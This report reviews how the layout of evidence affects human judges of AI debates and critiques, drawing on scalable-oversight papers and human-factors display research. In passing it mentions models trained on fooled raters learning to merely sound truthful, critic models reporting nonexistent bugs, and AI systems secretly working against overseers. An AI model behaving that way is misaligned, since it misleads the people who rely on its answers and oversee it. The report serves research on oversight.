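# How the layout of evidence affects human judges of AI debates and critiques

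## What a judge sees in debate and critique

Debate and critique are procedures for helping a person decide whether an AI system's answer is correct. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks one. In a critique, an AI system lists flaws in an answer, and the judge reads the list before deciding. Either way, the judge has to weigh a claim, the evidence for it, an objection, and perhaps a reply. A designer can put these texts side by side, stack them on one long page, or give each its own tab. The question is whether judges decide more accurately when the texts are side by side than when the same texts are spread over separate views.

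### Why judges need help

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate or rank outputs, then pushing the systems towards the kind of output that people rated highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where raters cannot do this. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can recognise success in others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives an everyday example in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*: a model writes code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. In *An alignment safety case sketch based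 on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect the difficulty to spread as systems match or pass human ability on a wide range of tasks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that if raters cannot separate the true from the plausible, training on their feedback will teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean handling a very large number of outputs. Most of these methods assume that checking the help is easier than checking the answer, an assumption that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.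 For instance, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less skill than finding it.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

Irving and colleagues described debate as a game:

1. Both AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a rival's false statement pass.

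Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which favours Alaska, but the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could reasonably have felt ready to decide at each stage. A judge who read the passport objection but missed the reply would have had a good reason to choose Alaska and still been wrong. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave it to experiments to show where that holds.

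In trials with human judges, experimenters usually simplify the game by supplying two answers, one of them correct, and assigning one to each debater. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that those words came from the story.

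*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter format. Each AI debater gets three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge reads the finished exchange without joining in. Formats also differ in turn order. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simultaneous turns, where each debater sees only earlier rounds, from sequential turns, where the second speaker can answer what the first has just written.

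Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which a single adviser must argue for one of two answers and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge questions the adviser and then picks an answer. The adviser gets double the character limit so that a round contains as much argument as a round of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to daily use, where a person often has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Consultancy has no opponent with its own quotations, so comparing it with debate tests a change in what the judge reads and provides little evidence about where a designer should put that material on the screen.

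Critique needs no opposing answer. In the version that Saunders and colleagues studied, a model answers a question, a model writes a criticism of the answer, and a person decides whether the criticism is valid and helpful. In one of their examples, the answer describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique objects that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. To decide, the judge needs the story, the answer and the critique, which already poses a small layout problem. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied critique to computer code. Their critic model quotes the lines it objects to and comments on each. The reader can keep some comments and discard others, which matters because a critic can report bugs that do not exist.

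### What counts as a correct judgment

Accuracy in these trials is how often judges choose the answer that the experimenters know is correct. With two options and the correct one placed at random, a judge who guesses scores 50% on average, so a score of 60% is ten points better than chance. Judges' prior knowledge can make this score harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues addressed this by using fiction, where background knowledge is nearly useless. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate.

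The 50% baseline does not apply to every task. Jain and colleagues had people check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, and scored their answers against labels from high-quality raters. They collapsed five ratings into "accurate" and "inaccurate", and counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake. If 80 out of 100 sentences were accurate, someone who always answered "accurate" would score 80% without reading them. Critiques of code may have no meaningful guessing rate. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs into working answers, then asked whether a critique had caught the particular bug.

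All of this assumes that a right answer exists and that somebody knows it. AISI's agenda explicitly makes a weak form of this assumption, that an output's quality is knowable in theory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect problems with the assumption, because human experts may well disagree about how much a given experiment matters for deciding whether an AI system is secretly working against its overseers. Trials with known answers are evidence about such judgments only by analogy.

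An average can also hide two opposite mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they warn that researchers have not agreed on common measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes one approach, which records the person's own answer before they see the AI's advice. Over-reliance then means switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance means staying wrong despite correct advice. When the person and the AI agree from the start, this method cannot show whether the person relied on the AI.

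Jain and colleagues compare people who have the AI's help with people who do not. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 two-option questions, and that people miss 30 of them alone and 45 with the AI's advice. Counting every acceptance of bad advice gives 45 cases of over-reliance, but the advice added only 15 errors to the 30 people make alone. The second count is more useful for judging a screen. In this report, over-reliance therefore means doing worse than one would alone because of following an AI that was wrong, and under-reliance means failing to use an AI's help when it was right. Both terms suit consultancy and critique better than debate, where one of the two advisers is wrong by design and believing that adviser is an error.

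### Content and layout

Content is which items the judge gets, and layout is where and when those items appear on the screen. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) gives an earlier, precise version of this distinction from cognitive science. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything a reader can infer quickly and easily from one can also be inferred quickly and easily from the other.

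Larkin and Simon compared sentences with diagrams in problems about pulleys and geometry, and much of their explanation concerns search. The facts needed for one inference may be far apart in a list, so the reader has to work down the list to collect them. In a diagram, those facts are often in the same place. Two debate screens with the same words in different layouts are informationally equivalent. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are also computationally equivalent, meaning that a judge who is tired after many cases can draw the same inferences as easily from either.

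A side-by-side layout keeps everything the judge must compare visible at once. Reviewers in *Tampered ML* (2026) saw two designs for a machine-learning experiment side by side, one original and one with a planted flaw, and chose the one they judged sounder. A scrolling page shows items one after another, as a debate transcript does, so adjacent items may be visible together but distant ones are not.

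Tabs show one section at a time. The UK government's design guidance (*Tabs*) advises against them where users might need to compare information, since people would have to memorise it and switch back and forth. Harvard's design guide (also *Tabs*) recommends columns for that purpose. Both are professional advice, not evidence from a controlled trial. Folded panels hide text under a heading until the reader opens it, like the drop-down menus in the fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built. An open panel pushes the text below it down the page, so two short panels can stay open together, which tabs do not allow. A designer can also attach notes to the text, as McAleese and colleagues did by tying each comment to a quoted passage.

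Real screens mix these layouts. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, judges saw the debate transcript in a right-hand panel and the debaters' quotations in a left-hand panel, rearranged in the order they appear in the story. The layout can also depend on the device. On a small screen, the UK government's tabs currently turn into a single page with the sections in order, so one person on a phone and another on a laptop could see different layouts in the same trial without anyone having planned it.

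### One example in three layouts

In an invented example, an AI system says that a health programme cut hospital admissions, and quotes a report: "admissions fell from 120 to 90". Its opponent quotes another line of the report: "the comparison group fell from 118 to 89".

The first quotation shows that admissions fell from 120 to 90, or 25%, in the programme's group. The second shows that they fell from 118 to 89, or 24.6%, among people who were not in the programme. If admissions in the programme's group had fallen at the comparison group's rate, they would have ended at about 90.5 instead of 90. If the two groups were alike to begin with, the programme made almost no difference. Both quotations are accurate, and the judge can see the problem only by combining them.

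| Layout | What the judge sees first | How the judge reaches the second quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | "admissions fell from 120 to 90" in the left column, "the comparison group fell from 118 to 89" in the right | It is already in view |
| Scrolling page | "admissions fell from 120 to 90", followed by the rest of the AI's argument | Scrolls down, until the first quotation leaves the screen |
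| Separate tabs | "admissions fell from 120 to 90" under an open tab, "For"; a second tab, "Against", is closed | Clicks "Against", which hides the first quotation |

The words are the same in every row. With tabs, the judge has to remember 120 and 90 or click back to see them, and a judge who never opens "Against" sees only the 25% fall. Deciding whether the programme worked is an integration task, which requires combining two or more items. Checking whether the report gives the figures 120 and 90 is a focused task, which depends on only one item, so the opponent's quotation doesn't help. Under the proximity compatibility principle, a rule from research on displays, items that people must combine mentally should be close together.

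Layout could affect whether the judge correctly rejects the claim (accuracy), how long that takes (time), and how sure the judge feels (confidence). These may not change together. A judge using tabs might write down the first pair of numbers and still reach the right verdict, but take a minute longer. If both columns are in view, the judge might feel surer than the evidence justifies because the screen looks complete, even if the report has a third relevant figure that neither side quoted.

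Combining the outcomes into one score can hide such differences. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of debate. This suits a trial of debate because it rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate unnecessarily. But a judge who gives the correct answer 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42, and so does one who gives it 75% after none. The score would therefore barely change if a layout saved two rounds but lowered judges' confidence in the correct answer from 80% to 75%.

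## Deciding which items must be seen together

A designer cannot put every item next to every other, so the first step is to list the smaller questions a judge answers on the way to a verdict and work out which items each question needs. To test whether two items must be seen together, the designer can use the definition of integration that Wickens, Boles and colleagues give in *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting*. A task requires integration when nobody can work out the best response to one item without knowing the value of another.

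To apply the test, the designer imagines changing one item and checks whether the answer changes. In the hospital example, suppose the opponent's quotation had been "the comparison group fell from 118 to 117". The programme would then look effective, so a judge needs both quotations to decide whether it worked. The change would not affect the focused task of checking the figures 120 and 90.

A debate judge may have to do two forms of integration, which *Proximity Compatibility in Medical Diagnosis Displays* (Haarbauer, 2001) takes from a 1995 paper by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell. Computational integration is arithmetic on several values, such as comparing a 25% fall with a 24.6% fall. Boolean integration is checking whether several conditions hold together, such as whether a quotation is genuine and also covers the right years.

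### The proximity compatibility principle

Wickens and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed the proximity compatibility principle in the 1980s for people who watch many instruments, such as pilots and plant operators. It says that items a person must combine should be kept together, and items a person must consider alone should be more separate. The same layout can therefore make one of a judge's questions easier to answer and another harder.

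Besides distance, Haarbauer's list of ways items can be "close" includes shared colour, shared form (two bars are closer in this sense than a bar and a written number), appearing at the same time instead of one after another, and being joined by a line. Items are closest when they are part of a single object. In an object display, several values control the shape of one figure, commonly a polygon with a spoke for each variable. Each value sets how far one corner lies from the centre, so changing any value changes the whole shape.

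Placing items close together saves movements of the eyes, head and attention, which are part of the access cost, the time and effort of bringing an item back into view. But nearby items can also interfere with each other. Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, describe a 1974 experiment by Eriksen and Eriksen in which people moved a lever left or right depending on a central letter. Letters on either side that called for the opposite movement slowed people down, especially when they were closer to the centre.

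Colour is supposed to work by grouping items. People tend to see items of the same colour as a set, and to remember them together, even when they are in different parts of the screen.

Two mechanisms may explain the effect of objects. People seem to take in the features of one object more or less at once, but separate items one by one. An object may also have an emergent feature, a pattern that exists only when the parts are seen together. Haarbauer gives the example of a rectangle whose width is a car's speed and whose height is its travel time. The area is the distance travelled, so a viewer can estimate the distance by looking, without multiplying.

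### Distance and colour: the stall experiments

Andre and Wickens tested distance and colour in three experiments in which students with no flight experience had to predict an aircraft stall, a dangerous loss of lift. On each trial a student saw a set of dials for 1.5 seconds. Three of the dials mattered: airspeed, bank (how far the aircraft is tilted) and the setting of the wing flaps. The dials then disappeared and a word appeared.

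On about 75% of trials, the word was "stall", and the student did an integration task, rating the likelihood of a stall from 1 to 10 with a rule learned beforehand that gave airspeed the most weight. On the other 25%, the word named one dial and the student had to recall its reading, which is a focused task. The students did not know which question was coming while they looked at the dials. Each completed 180 trials, with the three useful dials close together, at an intermediate distance or far apart.

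In two of the experiments, the screen included two blank dials as clutter. Nine students compared a single-colour display with one that gave each useful dial its own colour. The separate colours reliably slowed their stall predictions. They also made bank easier to recall but airspeed harder, because the equipment had too few colours and airspeed had to share white with the blank dials. Eight other students compared the single-colour display with one where the three useful dials were magenta and the blank ones white. Colouring the useful dials magenta reliably made students less accurate at recalling a single dial. Their stall predictions became more accurate, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

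The last experiment removed the blank dials and compared separate colours directly with a shared one. The ten students recalled single readings more accurately with separate colours. They predicted stalls somewhat better with the shared colour, but the difference was again not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Andre and Wickens concluded that colour follows the principle. Their results support its claim about focused tasks better than its claim about integration, since colour reliably affected stall predictions in only one of the three experiments, where it changed their speed but not their accuracy. Haarbauer, drawing on the wider literature, doubts that colour is an effective form of closeness at all.

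The results for distance contradicted the principle. With blank dials on the screen, students predicted stalls most accurately when the useful dials were farthest apart, and performance across the two tasks was generally worst at the intermediate distance. Andre and Wickens explain this by the gap between the useful dials and the blank ones. It averaged 11.29 cm in the far arrangement, 9.54 cm in the close one and 7.67 cm in the intermediate one, and errors rose as it shrank. Three arrangements are not much evidence for an explanation, but the experiment without blank dials supports it, because spacing had no reliable effect on either task there. But ten students could easily be too few to detect a modest benefit, and the errors did lean in the direction the principle predicts.

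Every dial in these experiments was visible at once, so the results suggest that a judge who can already see both quotations may gain little from having them moved a few centimetres closer. The results don't show what happens when opening one quotation hides the other.

Grouping may also work through either position or colour. Andre and Wickens describe a 1986 experiment by Harwood and colleagues in which people followed two imaginary teams searching for treasure and decided how to share out resources. Grouping the information by either position or colour made people faster, but using both made them no faster than using one.

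### Object displays and the weighing of cues

The principle has had better support when "close" means that the items are parts of one object. Wickens, Boles and colleagues had eight students monitor two simulated systems, each with an output that depended on two inputs. At unpredictable times, one system's output stopped following its usual formula, and the student had to detect which system had failed. Students could not detect the failure from any single value, so they had to integrate several.

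When the formula added the inputs, students took 5.1 seconds to detect a failure with separate bar graphs and 3.9 seconds with a polygon. When it multiplied them, they took 4.4 and 3.0 seconds. Both displays took up the same visual angle, so shorter eye movements don't explain the polygon's advantage. Students eventually detected practically every failure with either display, so the results show a difference in speed but don't settle whether either display improves accuracy.

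*The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress* (Wickens, 1990) reports a version of the stall task with an object display. Compared with separate bars, the object helped people predict stalls but made individual readings harder to recall. Giving each part of the object its own colour improved recall without disrupting prediction, although the gain in accuracy came with slower responses. *Graphical Information Processing* (Carswell, 1988) tested the principle more widely, using thirteen kinds of two-variable graph and four tasks, each performed by a different group of 15 people. The results generally matched the principle's predictions, and on the more integrative tasks, people did best with graphs that combined similar elements in one object.

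Not all the results were so favourable. In *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Wickens (1991) describes a study in which people monitored the temperatures of five heated chambers for faults. They did best with separate bars and worse with a pentagon, and a cartoon face whose features stood for the temperatures gave no benefit. In a later study, people had to average five changing values, which requires all of them, and they did clearly better with the pentagon. A third study, meant to explain the difference, again found an advantage for bars, and Wickens calls the matter unresolved.

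Barnett and Wickens (1988) ran the experiment closest to weighing evidence. People used a series of cues to decide whether to continue or abort a simulated flight mission. Each cue had a diagnosticity (how strongly it pointed to one decision) and a reliability (how far it could be trusted). A cue's total worth was the product of the two.

Suppose one cue has a diagnosticity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5, and another has a diagnosticity of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9. Multiplying diagnosticity by reliability gives 0.40 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so the second should count for more, although it is less striking. A judge faces much the same problem when one debater has a dramatic quotation from a doubtful source and the other has a modest one from a good source.

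According to Wickens's 1991 account, people combined the two numbers better when they saw them as a rectangle than as separate bars. The rectangle's advantage disappeared when people had to attend to only one of the numbers, as the principle predicts.

Accounts of the same experiment differ on whether the distance between cues matters. Wickens reports that people also combined *different* cues better when the cues were close in space and time. But Andre and Wickens found no significant benefit from putting the four cues in the centre of the screen instead of in separate places, and Haarbauer also reports no significant effect of distance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for showing a cue's strength and reliability together, but weak evidence for moving separate cues closer together.

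People can also weigh cues badly for reasons that a layout may not fix. Wickens describes three other experiments in which people monitored a changing process using cues that were not equally informative. The more realistic and complex the task became, the more people treated the cues as if they were.

### The rival account: emergent features

By the late 1980s, other researchers had begun to doubt that the benefit came from showing data as a single object. Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989) argued in *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance* that the benefit comes from an emergent feature that corresponds to the answer, and that separate bars can have one too.

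Suppose a machine's output should always be the average of its two inputs. A designer draws the three values as evenly spaced bars, with the output in the middle. If the inputs are 4 and 8 and the machine is working, the output is 6 and the tops of the bars form a straight line. If the output rises to 9, the line bends. The viewer can see the fault without calculating an average, even though the bars are separate objects.

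In two studies, Sanderson and colleagues found that a bar graph with a strong feature of this kind beat an object display on an integration task. They could not replicate or generalise the advantage that Wickens and his colleagues had found for object displays. *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection* (Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach, 1988), an earlier report from the same group, describes the defeat of a triangle display that had won against weaker bar graphs in previous research. Haarbauer notes that several of the earlier experiments had staggered the bars to remove any salient pattern. Those experiments compared an object that had a pattern with bars that had none, so they could not show whether the the object's advantage came from being an object or from having a pattern.

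The accounts disagree about whether a display drawn as a single object helps people combine its values when the object's shape is irrelevant to the question. It should help if being one object is enough. If people need a relevant pattern, it should not help, and a bar graph with such a pattern should work better.

The direct tests favour the emergent-features account. Besides the two bar-graph results, Haarbauer reports a 1991 experiment by Buttigieg and Sanderson in which an object beat a bar graph only when the object had a useful emergent feature. *A comparison of the augmented bar display and the object display* describes two more tests. Adding the object's extra information to a bar display could improve performance on an integration task, and people did poorly with an object whose extra information was irrelevant to the task.

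The rectangle in Barnett and Wickens's experiment can't show which account is right, because it is a single object and its area is also the product of its sides, and the task was to multiply.

Wickens and Carswell responded by giving emergent features a larger role in the principle. They also distinguished two forms of it. In the strong form, separate displays are better for focused tasks and object displays are better for integration. In the weak form, object displays are better for both, but by less on focused tasks. The weak form came partly from Bennett and Flach's 1992 review of 39 experiments, in which people generally did better with object displays on both kinds of task. The extra advantage for integration appeared only as a trend of marginal and non-significant results, which is hard to distinguish from object displays simply being better in those experiments.

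Haarbauer compared an object display, a bar graph and a table of numbers on diagnosis tasks modelled on a real system for classifying patients with sepsis. The object display was best when every variable mattered equally. Its lead shrank but did not disappear when some variables mattered more than others, as is nearly always the case with evidence in a debate.

For someone designing a judge's screen, the emergent-features account better explains why some displays make items easy to combine. The proximity compatibility principle is still useful for sorting the judge's questions and also covers effects with no obvious emergent feature, such as a shared colour making single dials harder to recall.

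### Sorting the judge's questions

The table below applies the sorting test to the hospital example, in which the AI system quotes the fall in admissions for the programme and its opponent quotes the fall for the comparison group.

| Judge's question | What the judge needs | Kind of task | Consequence for the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the quotation support the claim? | The claim; "admissions fell from 120 to 90" | Integration. The quotation would establish that admissions fell, but "cut" means that the programme caused the fall | Show the claim and its quotation together |
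| Does the rebuttal answer it? | The claim and both quotations | Integration. The judge compares a 25% fall with a 24.6% fall | Show both quotations together, with the claim |
| Is the source reliable? | Who counted the admissions, and how | Focused. Changing the opponent's quotation would not change the answer | A separate view is acceptable |
| Which side wins? | The answers to the other three questions | Integration. The judge weighs how much each point matters and how far to trust it | Keep short notes of those answers beside the quotations |

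The classification depends on the case. Both debaters here quote the same report, so if it is unreliable, both quotations are weaker. If they had quoted different reports, the judge would also have to compare the reports' trustworthiness, which is an integration task. Even with one report, the judge can investigate its reliability separately but has to combine the result with the strength of the evidence before deciding who wins, as Barnett and Wickens's subjects did with their cues. The details of how the report counted admissions can therefore stay in a separate view, while a note such as "hospital records, complete" belongs next to the quotation.

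Judges also need some items for more than one question. The quotation about 120 and 90 has to be near the claim for one question and near the opponent's quotation for another. Andre and Wickens describe the same problem with airspeed, which a pilot combines with one set of readings to navigate and with another to judge stability. No single position is right for both, and Andre and Wickens suggest using colour as well as position.

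When space runs out, a designer can reasonably set priorities by asking how often each question comes up and how serious a mistake on it would be. In this example, the comparison of the two quotations should come first, because a judge who misses it will probably accept a claim that the report does not support.

### When the items have to be read

Most of these experiments used dials, bars and shapes, but a judge of a debate mostly reads sentences, so the two mechanisms proposed for objects largely don't apply. Nobody can take in two sentences at a glance as one figure, and two paragraphs side by side form no pattern that shows whether one refutes the other. A box around a claim and its rebuttal may show the judge that they belong together, but the judge still has to compare them, which means finding the relevant words and holding one passage in mind while reading the other.

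In *Spatial Layout of Displayed Information*, Wickens and Vincow (1993) showed people tables of words and numbers about utilities such as gas and electricity, with attributes such as cost and amount. Some questions only required people to locate a piece of information. Others required a simple combination of pieces, and the hardest required multiplication or division. The information needed for an answer was either within one panel of the table or split between panels.

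Splitting the information reduced accuracy only on the hardest questions. Wickens and Vincow attribute this to interference between searching the table and keeping numbers in working memory. This result is the most relevant one here to a judge's screen because people had to read the items and the effect was on accuracy. It suggests that separating items will do the most harm on questions like the second one in the table, where the judge has to calculate and compare two percentages, and little harm when the judge is looking up a single fact.

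Some evidence suggests that form matters too. Boles and Wickens (1983), in *A Comparison of Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Display Formats*, flashed pairs of numbers for 150 milliseconds, each as either a bar or a written word such as "nine". When people had to add the two numbers or apply a rule to the pair, they made fewer errors if both were in the same form. When they had to judge each number separately, they did better with mixed forms. In a second experiment, matching forms made people faster at applying the rule but gave no advantage for addition. A single flashed word is much simpler than a paragraph, but showing one debater's figures in a chart and the other's in a sentence may still make them harder to compare.

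Reading also gives the judge more choice about how to decide. *Information Displays and Decision Processes*, a review of research on displays, proposes that people balance accuracy against effort, and that the form, organisation and order of information change how much effort each strategy seems to need. Unlike the students in the stall experiments, who had a rule to follow and knew which dials it used, a judge with two long arguments has to work out which sentences bear on each other. If matching each claim to its rebuttal takes too much work, the judge may read each side once and choose the one that sounds better overall.

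A designer can sometimes turn sentences into a table or chart. The four hospital figures would fit in a small table, with 120 and 90 directly above 118 and 89. They could also be drawn as two lines on a chart, one falling by 30 admissions and the other by 29. The lines would be almost parallel, an emergent feature that shows both groups improved by about the same amount. But the judge then depends on whoever chose those four numbers and left out the rest of the report. The chart also cannot show whether the two groups were alike to begin with, so the judge still has to read how the report chose its comparison group.

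## Choosing between one screen and several views

The items a judge has to combine may not all fit on one screen. Four short quotations will fit, but two long arguments with their sources probably won't, in which case the designer has to shrink the text, let it scroll or put some of it behind tabs. Most experiments comparing one screen with several views have found that people work faster when everything they need is in view. The evidence that they also make fewer mistakes is weaker and depends on the task.

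### Access cost and memorising

A judge can look again at either of two side-by-side quotations just by moving their eyes, but if one is behind a tab, they have to click the tab, wait for the page and find the right line again.

People tend to leave information on the screen and look at it when they need it, but they memorise more when a second look takes more effort. Jang and Schunn (2011), in *Performance Benefits of Spatially Distributed Versus Stacked Information on Integration Tasks*, describe a copying experiment by Fu and Gray in which people had to press a key and wait one second to see the original. The one-second delay led them to spend extra time memorising instead of looking again.

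People memorise little when they can look back instead. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, people who could always see the original memorised and placed just under one item per look. In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, people held an average of about one feature in memory, rising to about two as looking back took more movement. Both figures are well below what people can hold in laboratory memory tests.

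A second look helps more when there is more to remember. In the visual search experiments of *Don't hide the instruction manual*, people looked for either one or four shapes, and some could check the shapes again during the search. Checking again had a measurable benefit when people looked for four shapes, but not when they looked for one. A judge can probably remember one number while switching between tabs. But in the hospital example, the judge has to remember four numbers (120, 90, 118 and 89) and which group each belongs to.

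### Pages on a wall and pages in a binder

Jang and Schunn compared two ways of presenting the same 24 printed pages. Some students saw them spread over a wall, in a display about five and a half feet wide. Others had them in a binder and could see only one page at a time. Everyone could take notes.

The integration task was to predict how many deer would survive in each of five regions. Four pages gave the rules, and twenty gave the temperature or snow depth over ten days. Under the rules, for example, an adult deer lost 5 lb on a day of extreme cold and another 7 lb if the snow was deep. Once the losses in a region reached 30 lb, the adult population there fell from 100 to 80. Three days of extreme cold and deep snow would bring the losses to 36 lb, but no single page had all the information needed to work this out. For comparison, other students solved arithmetic problems using the same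 number of pages, but each problem was complete on one page.

On the deer task, students averaged 10.6 minutes with the wall and 16.8 with the binder. On the arithmetic, they averaged 8.3 minutes with either. Having everything in view therefore helped only when students had to combine information from several pages, as the proximity compatibility principle predicts.

Jang and Schunn estimate that turning pages accounts for at most one minute of the six-minute gap, and they suspect that students with the binder spent much of the rest memorising. To check, they repeated the deer task with 33 students and interrupted them near the end with a surprise memory test on the last four pages. On one temperature page, students with the binder recalled 33% of the values and students with the wall recalled 19%. Over all four pages, the figures were 15.3% and 13.1%, a difference that could easily be chance,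 so the test only partly supports the memorising explanation.

The experimenters also recorded page visits for a subset of students, who went back to the rules 13.3 times on average with the binder and 3.8 times with the wall. Jang and Schunn suggest that the effort of memorising data may have made the rules easier to forget. If so, a judge trying to remember one side's figures might forget the question those figures were supposed to answer.

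### From a wall to an ordinary monitor

This research began with weather forecasters. Jang and Schunn report that forecasters in a 2007 study by Trafton and colleagues made predictions more than 50% faster with maps posted along a wall than with maps shown one at a time on a computer, and were no less accurate. *Unpacking the temporal advantage of distributing complex visual displays* (Jang, Trickett and colleagues, 2012) probably describes the same experiment in more detail, since the researchers overlap and the numbers agree. In it, ten trainee forecasters took 26.1 minutes with the wall and 40.7 with the computer.

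The forecasters at the computer constantly looked back at maps instead of relying on memory. This was easy because their software opened a map as soon as the pointer passed over its name. They viewed 253 maps on average, of which 81% were repeats, compared with 86 on the wall, of which 38% were repeats. Each look averaged 3.2 seconds on the computer and 6.9 on the wall. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 13.5 minutes of looking at maps on the computer and 9.9 on the wall. That difference would account for only about a quarter of the gap, so the forecasters must have lost the rest of the time in other ways, perhaps in working out which map to open next.

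A wall of paper differs from a monitor in more than layout, so Jang and colleagues ran the deer task again, first comparing a wall with a monitor and then showing both layouts on the same 17-inch monitor. The monitor-only version is the closest of these experiments to a judge's screen. Students saw either four pages at once, one in each quarter of the screen, or a single page in one quarter with the rest empty. The pages were the same size either way.

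The four-page layout still saved about three minutes. Eye tracking showed that students who saw one page at a time adapted by looking longer at each item on their first visit. They went back to earlier pages only 11 times, compared with 54 times for those who saw four pages. They also spent more time looking away from the screen, presumably taking notes (10.8 minutes compared with 7.9), and rated the task as slightly more demanding (3.1 compared with 2.5 on a nine-point scale).

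| Experiment | Task and layouts | People | Minutes: in view together / one at a time | Accuracy: in view together / one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Weather forecasts, wall or monitor | 10 | 26.1 / 40.7 | No significant difference |
| Jang and Schunn | Arithmetic, wall or binder | 39 | 8.3 / 8.3 | 95.7% / 94.9% |
| Jang and Schunn | Deer, wall or binder | 39 | 10.6 / 16.8 | 75.5% / 79.0% |
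| Jang and Schunn | Deer with memory test, wall or binder | 33 | 10.0 / 14.7 | 76.8% / 83.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | Deer, wall or monitor | 42 | 13.8 / 19.7 | 79% / 77% |
| Jang and colleagues | Deer, four pages or one on a monitor | 40 | 14.9 / 18.1 | 81% / 82% |

None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, but small experiments can miss real effects. In an average of the four deer experiments, weighted by precision, people who saw one page at a time were about 3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the pages together, with a 95% range from roughly 2 points less accurate to 7 points more accurate. Seeing the pages together probably improved accuracy on this task only slightly, if at all.

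That conclusion has limits. Three of the four experiments excluded people who scored below 50%, so a layout that made a few people fail completely could have gone unnoticed. The students also had unlimited time, wrote things down and followed exact rules. They could make up for an awkward layout by taking longer, which a judge on a deadline may not be able to do.

### Noticing a fault and explaining it

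Layout affected accuracy in an experiment where people had to work out what had gone wrong in a simulated power plant. The displays showed the plant's purposes and the equipment that served them, and people had to reason from one to the other. Researchers compared displays that put these related items close in space but not in time, close in time but not in space, or close in both.

People *detected* faults fastest when related items were close in space but not in time. They *diagnosed* faults fastest and most accurately when the items were close in both. Closeness in space and time also helped in search tasks, where people had to follow the links between purposes and equipment.

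A plausible explanation is that people can notice a fault from a single odd reading, so extra items distract them, but they have to connect several readings to explain it. Judging a debate may involve both tasks. A judge could spot a suspicious quotation more quickly on a sparse screen and still need the fuller one to work out whether the quotation changes the answer.

*Ecological displays, information integration, and display format* (2014) reports a similar result with much smaller screens. Novices took photographs with a manual camera, using displays that either spread the relevant information over different screens or brought it together. They did better when the information was together, and the advantage mattered for complex tasks.

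That experiment also found that grouping information by how the camera worked supported overall performance better than grouping it by the steps of the control task. On a judge's screen, the first would resemble keeping each claim with its evidence, and the second would resemble a page of claims to read followed by a page of sources to check. Photography is very different from judging arguments, but a designer planning to give each step of a review checklist its own tab might reasonably also try keeping claims and evidence together.

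### What a single screen costs

Putting everything on one screen can create clutter, where irrelevant items near the one people need make them slower or less accurate. Kroft and Wickens studied this with student pilots, who answered questions using a navigation map and a map of air hazards, either overlaid or shown separately. When a question required both maps, pilots answered faster and more accurately with the overlaid maps. But Jang and colleagues note that a large overlaid map slowed pilots down when a question was about only one of the maps.

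Arguments can't usefully be printed on top of one another, so the displays that kept the maps apart are more relevant to a judge's screen. One showed two small maps side by side, and the other showed one large map at a time. Jang and Schunn compared the published figures for these two displays. Pilots were about a second faster with the large single map when a question concerned one map, and took about the same time with either display when it concerned both. Overall accuracy was around 85% with either display. Kroft and Wickens did not test this comparison statistically, but it suggests that a side-by-side layout may lose its advantage if everything has to shrink to fit.

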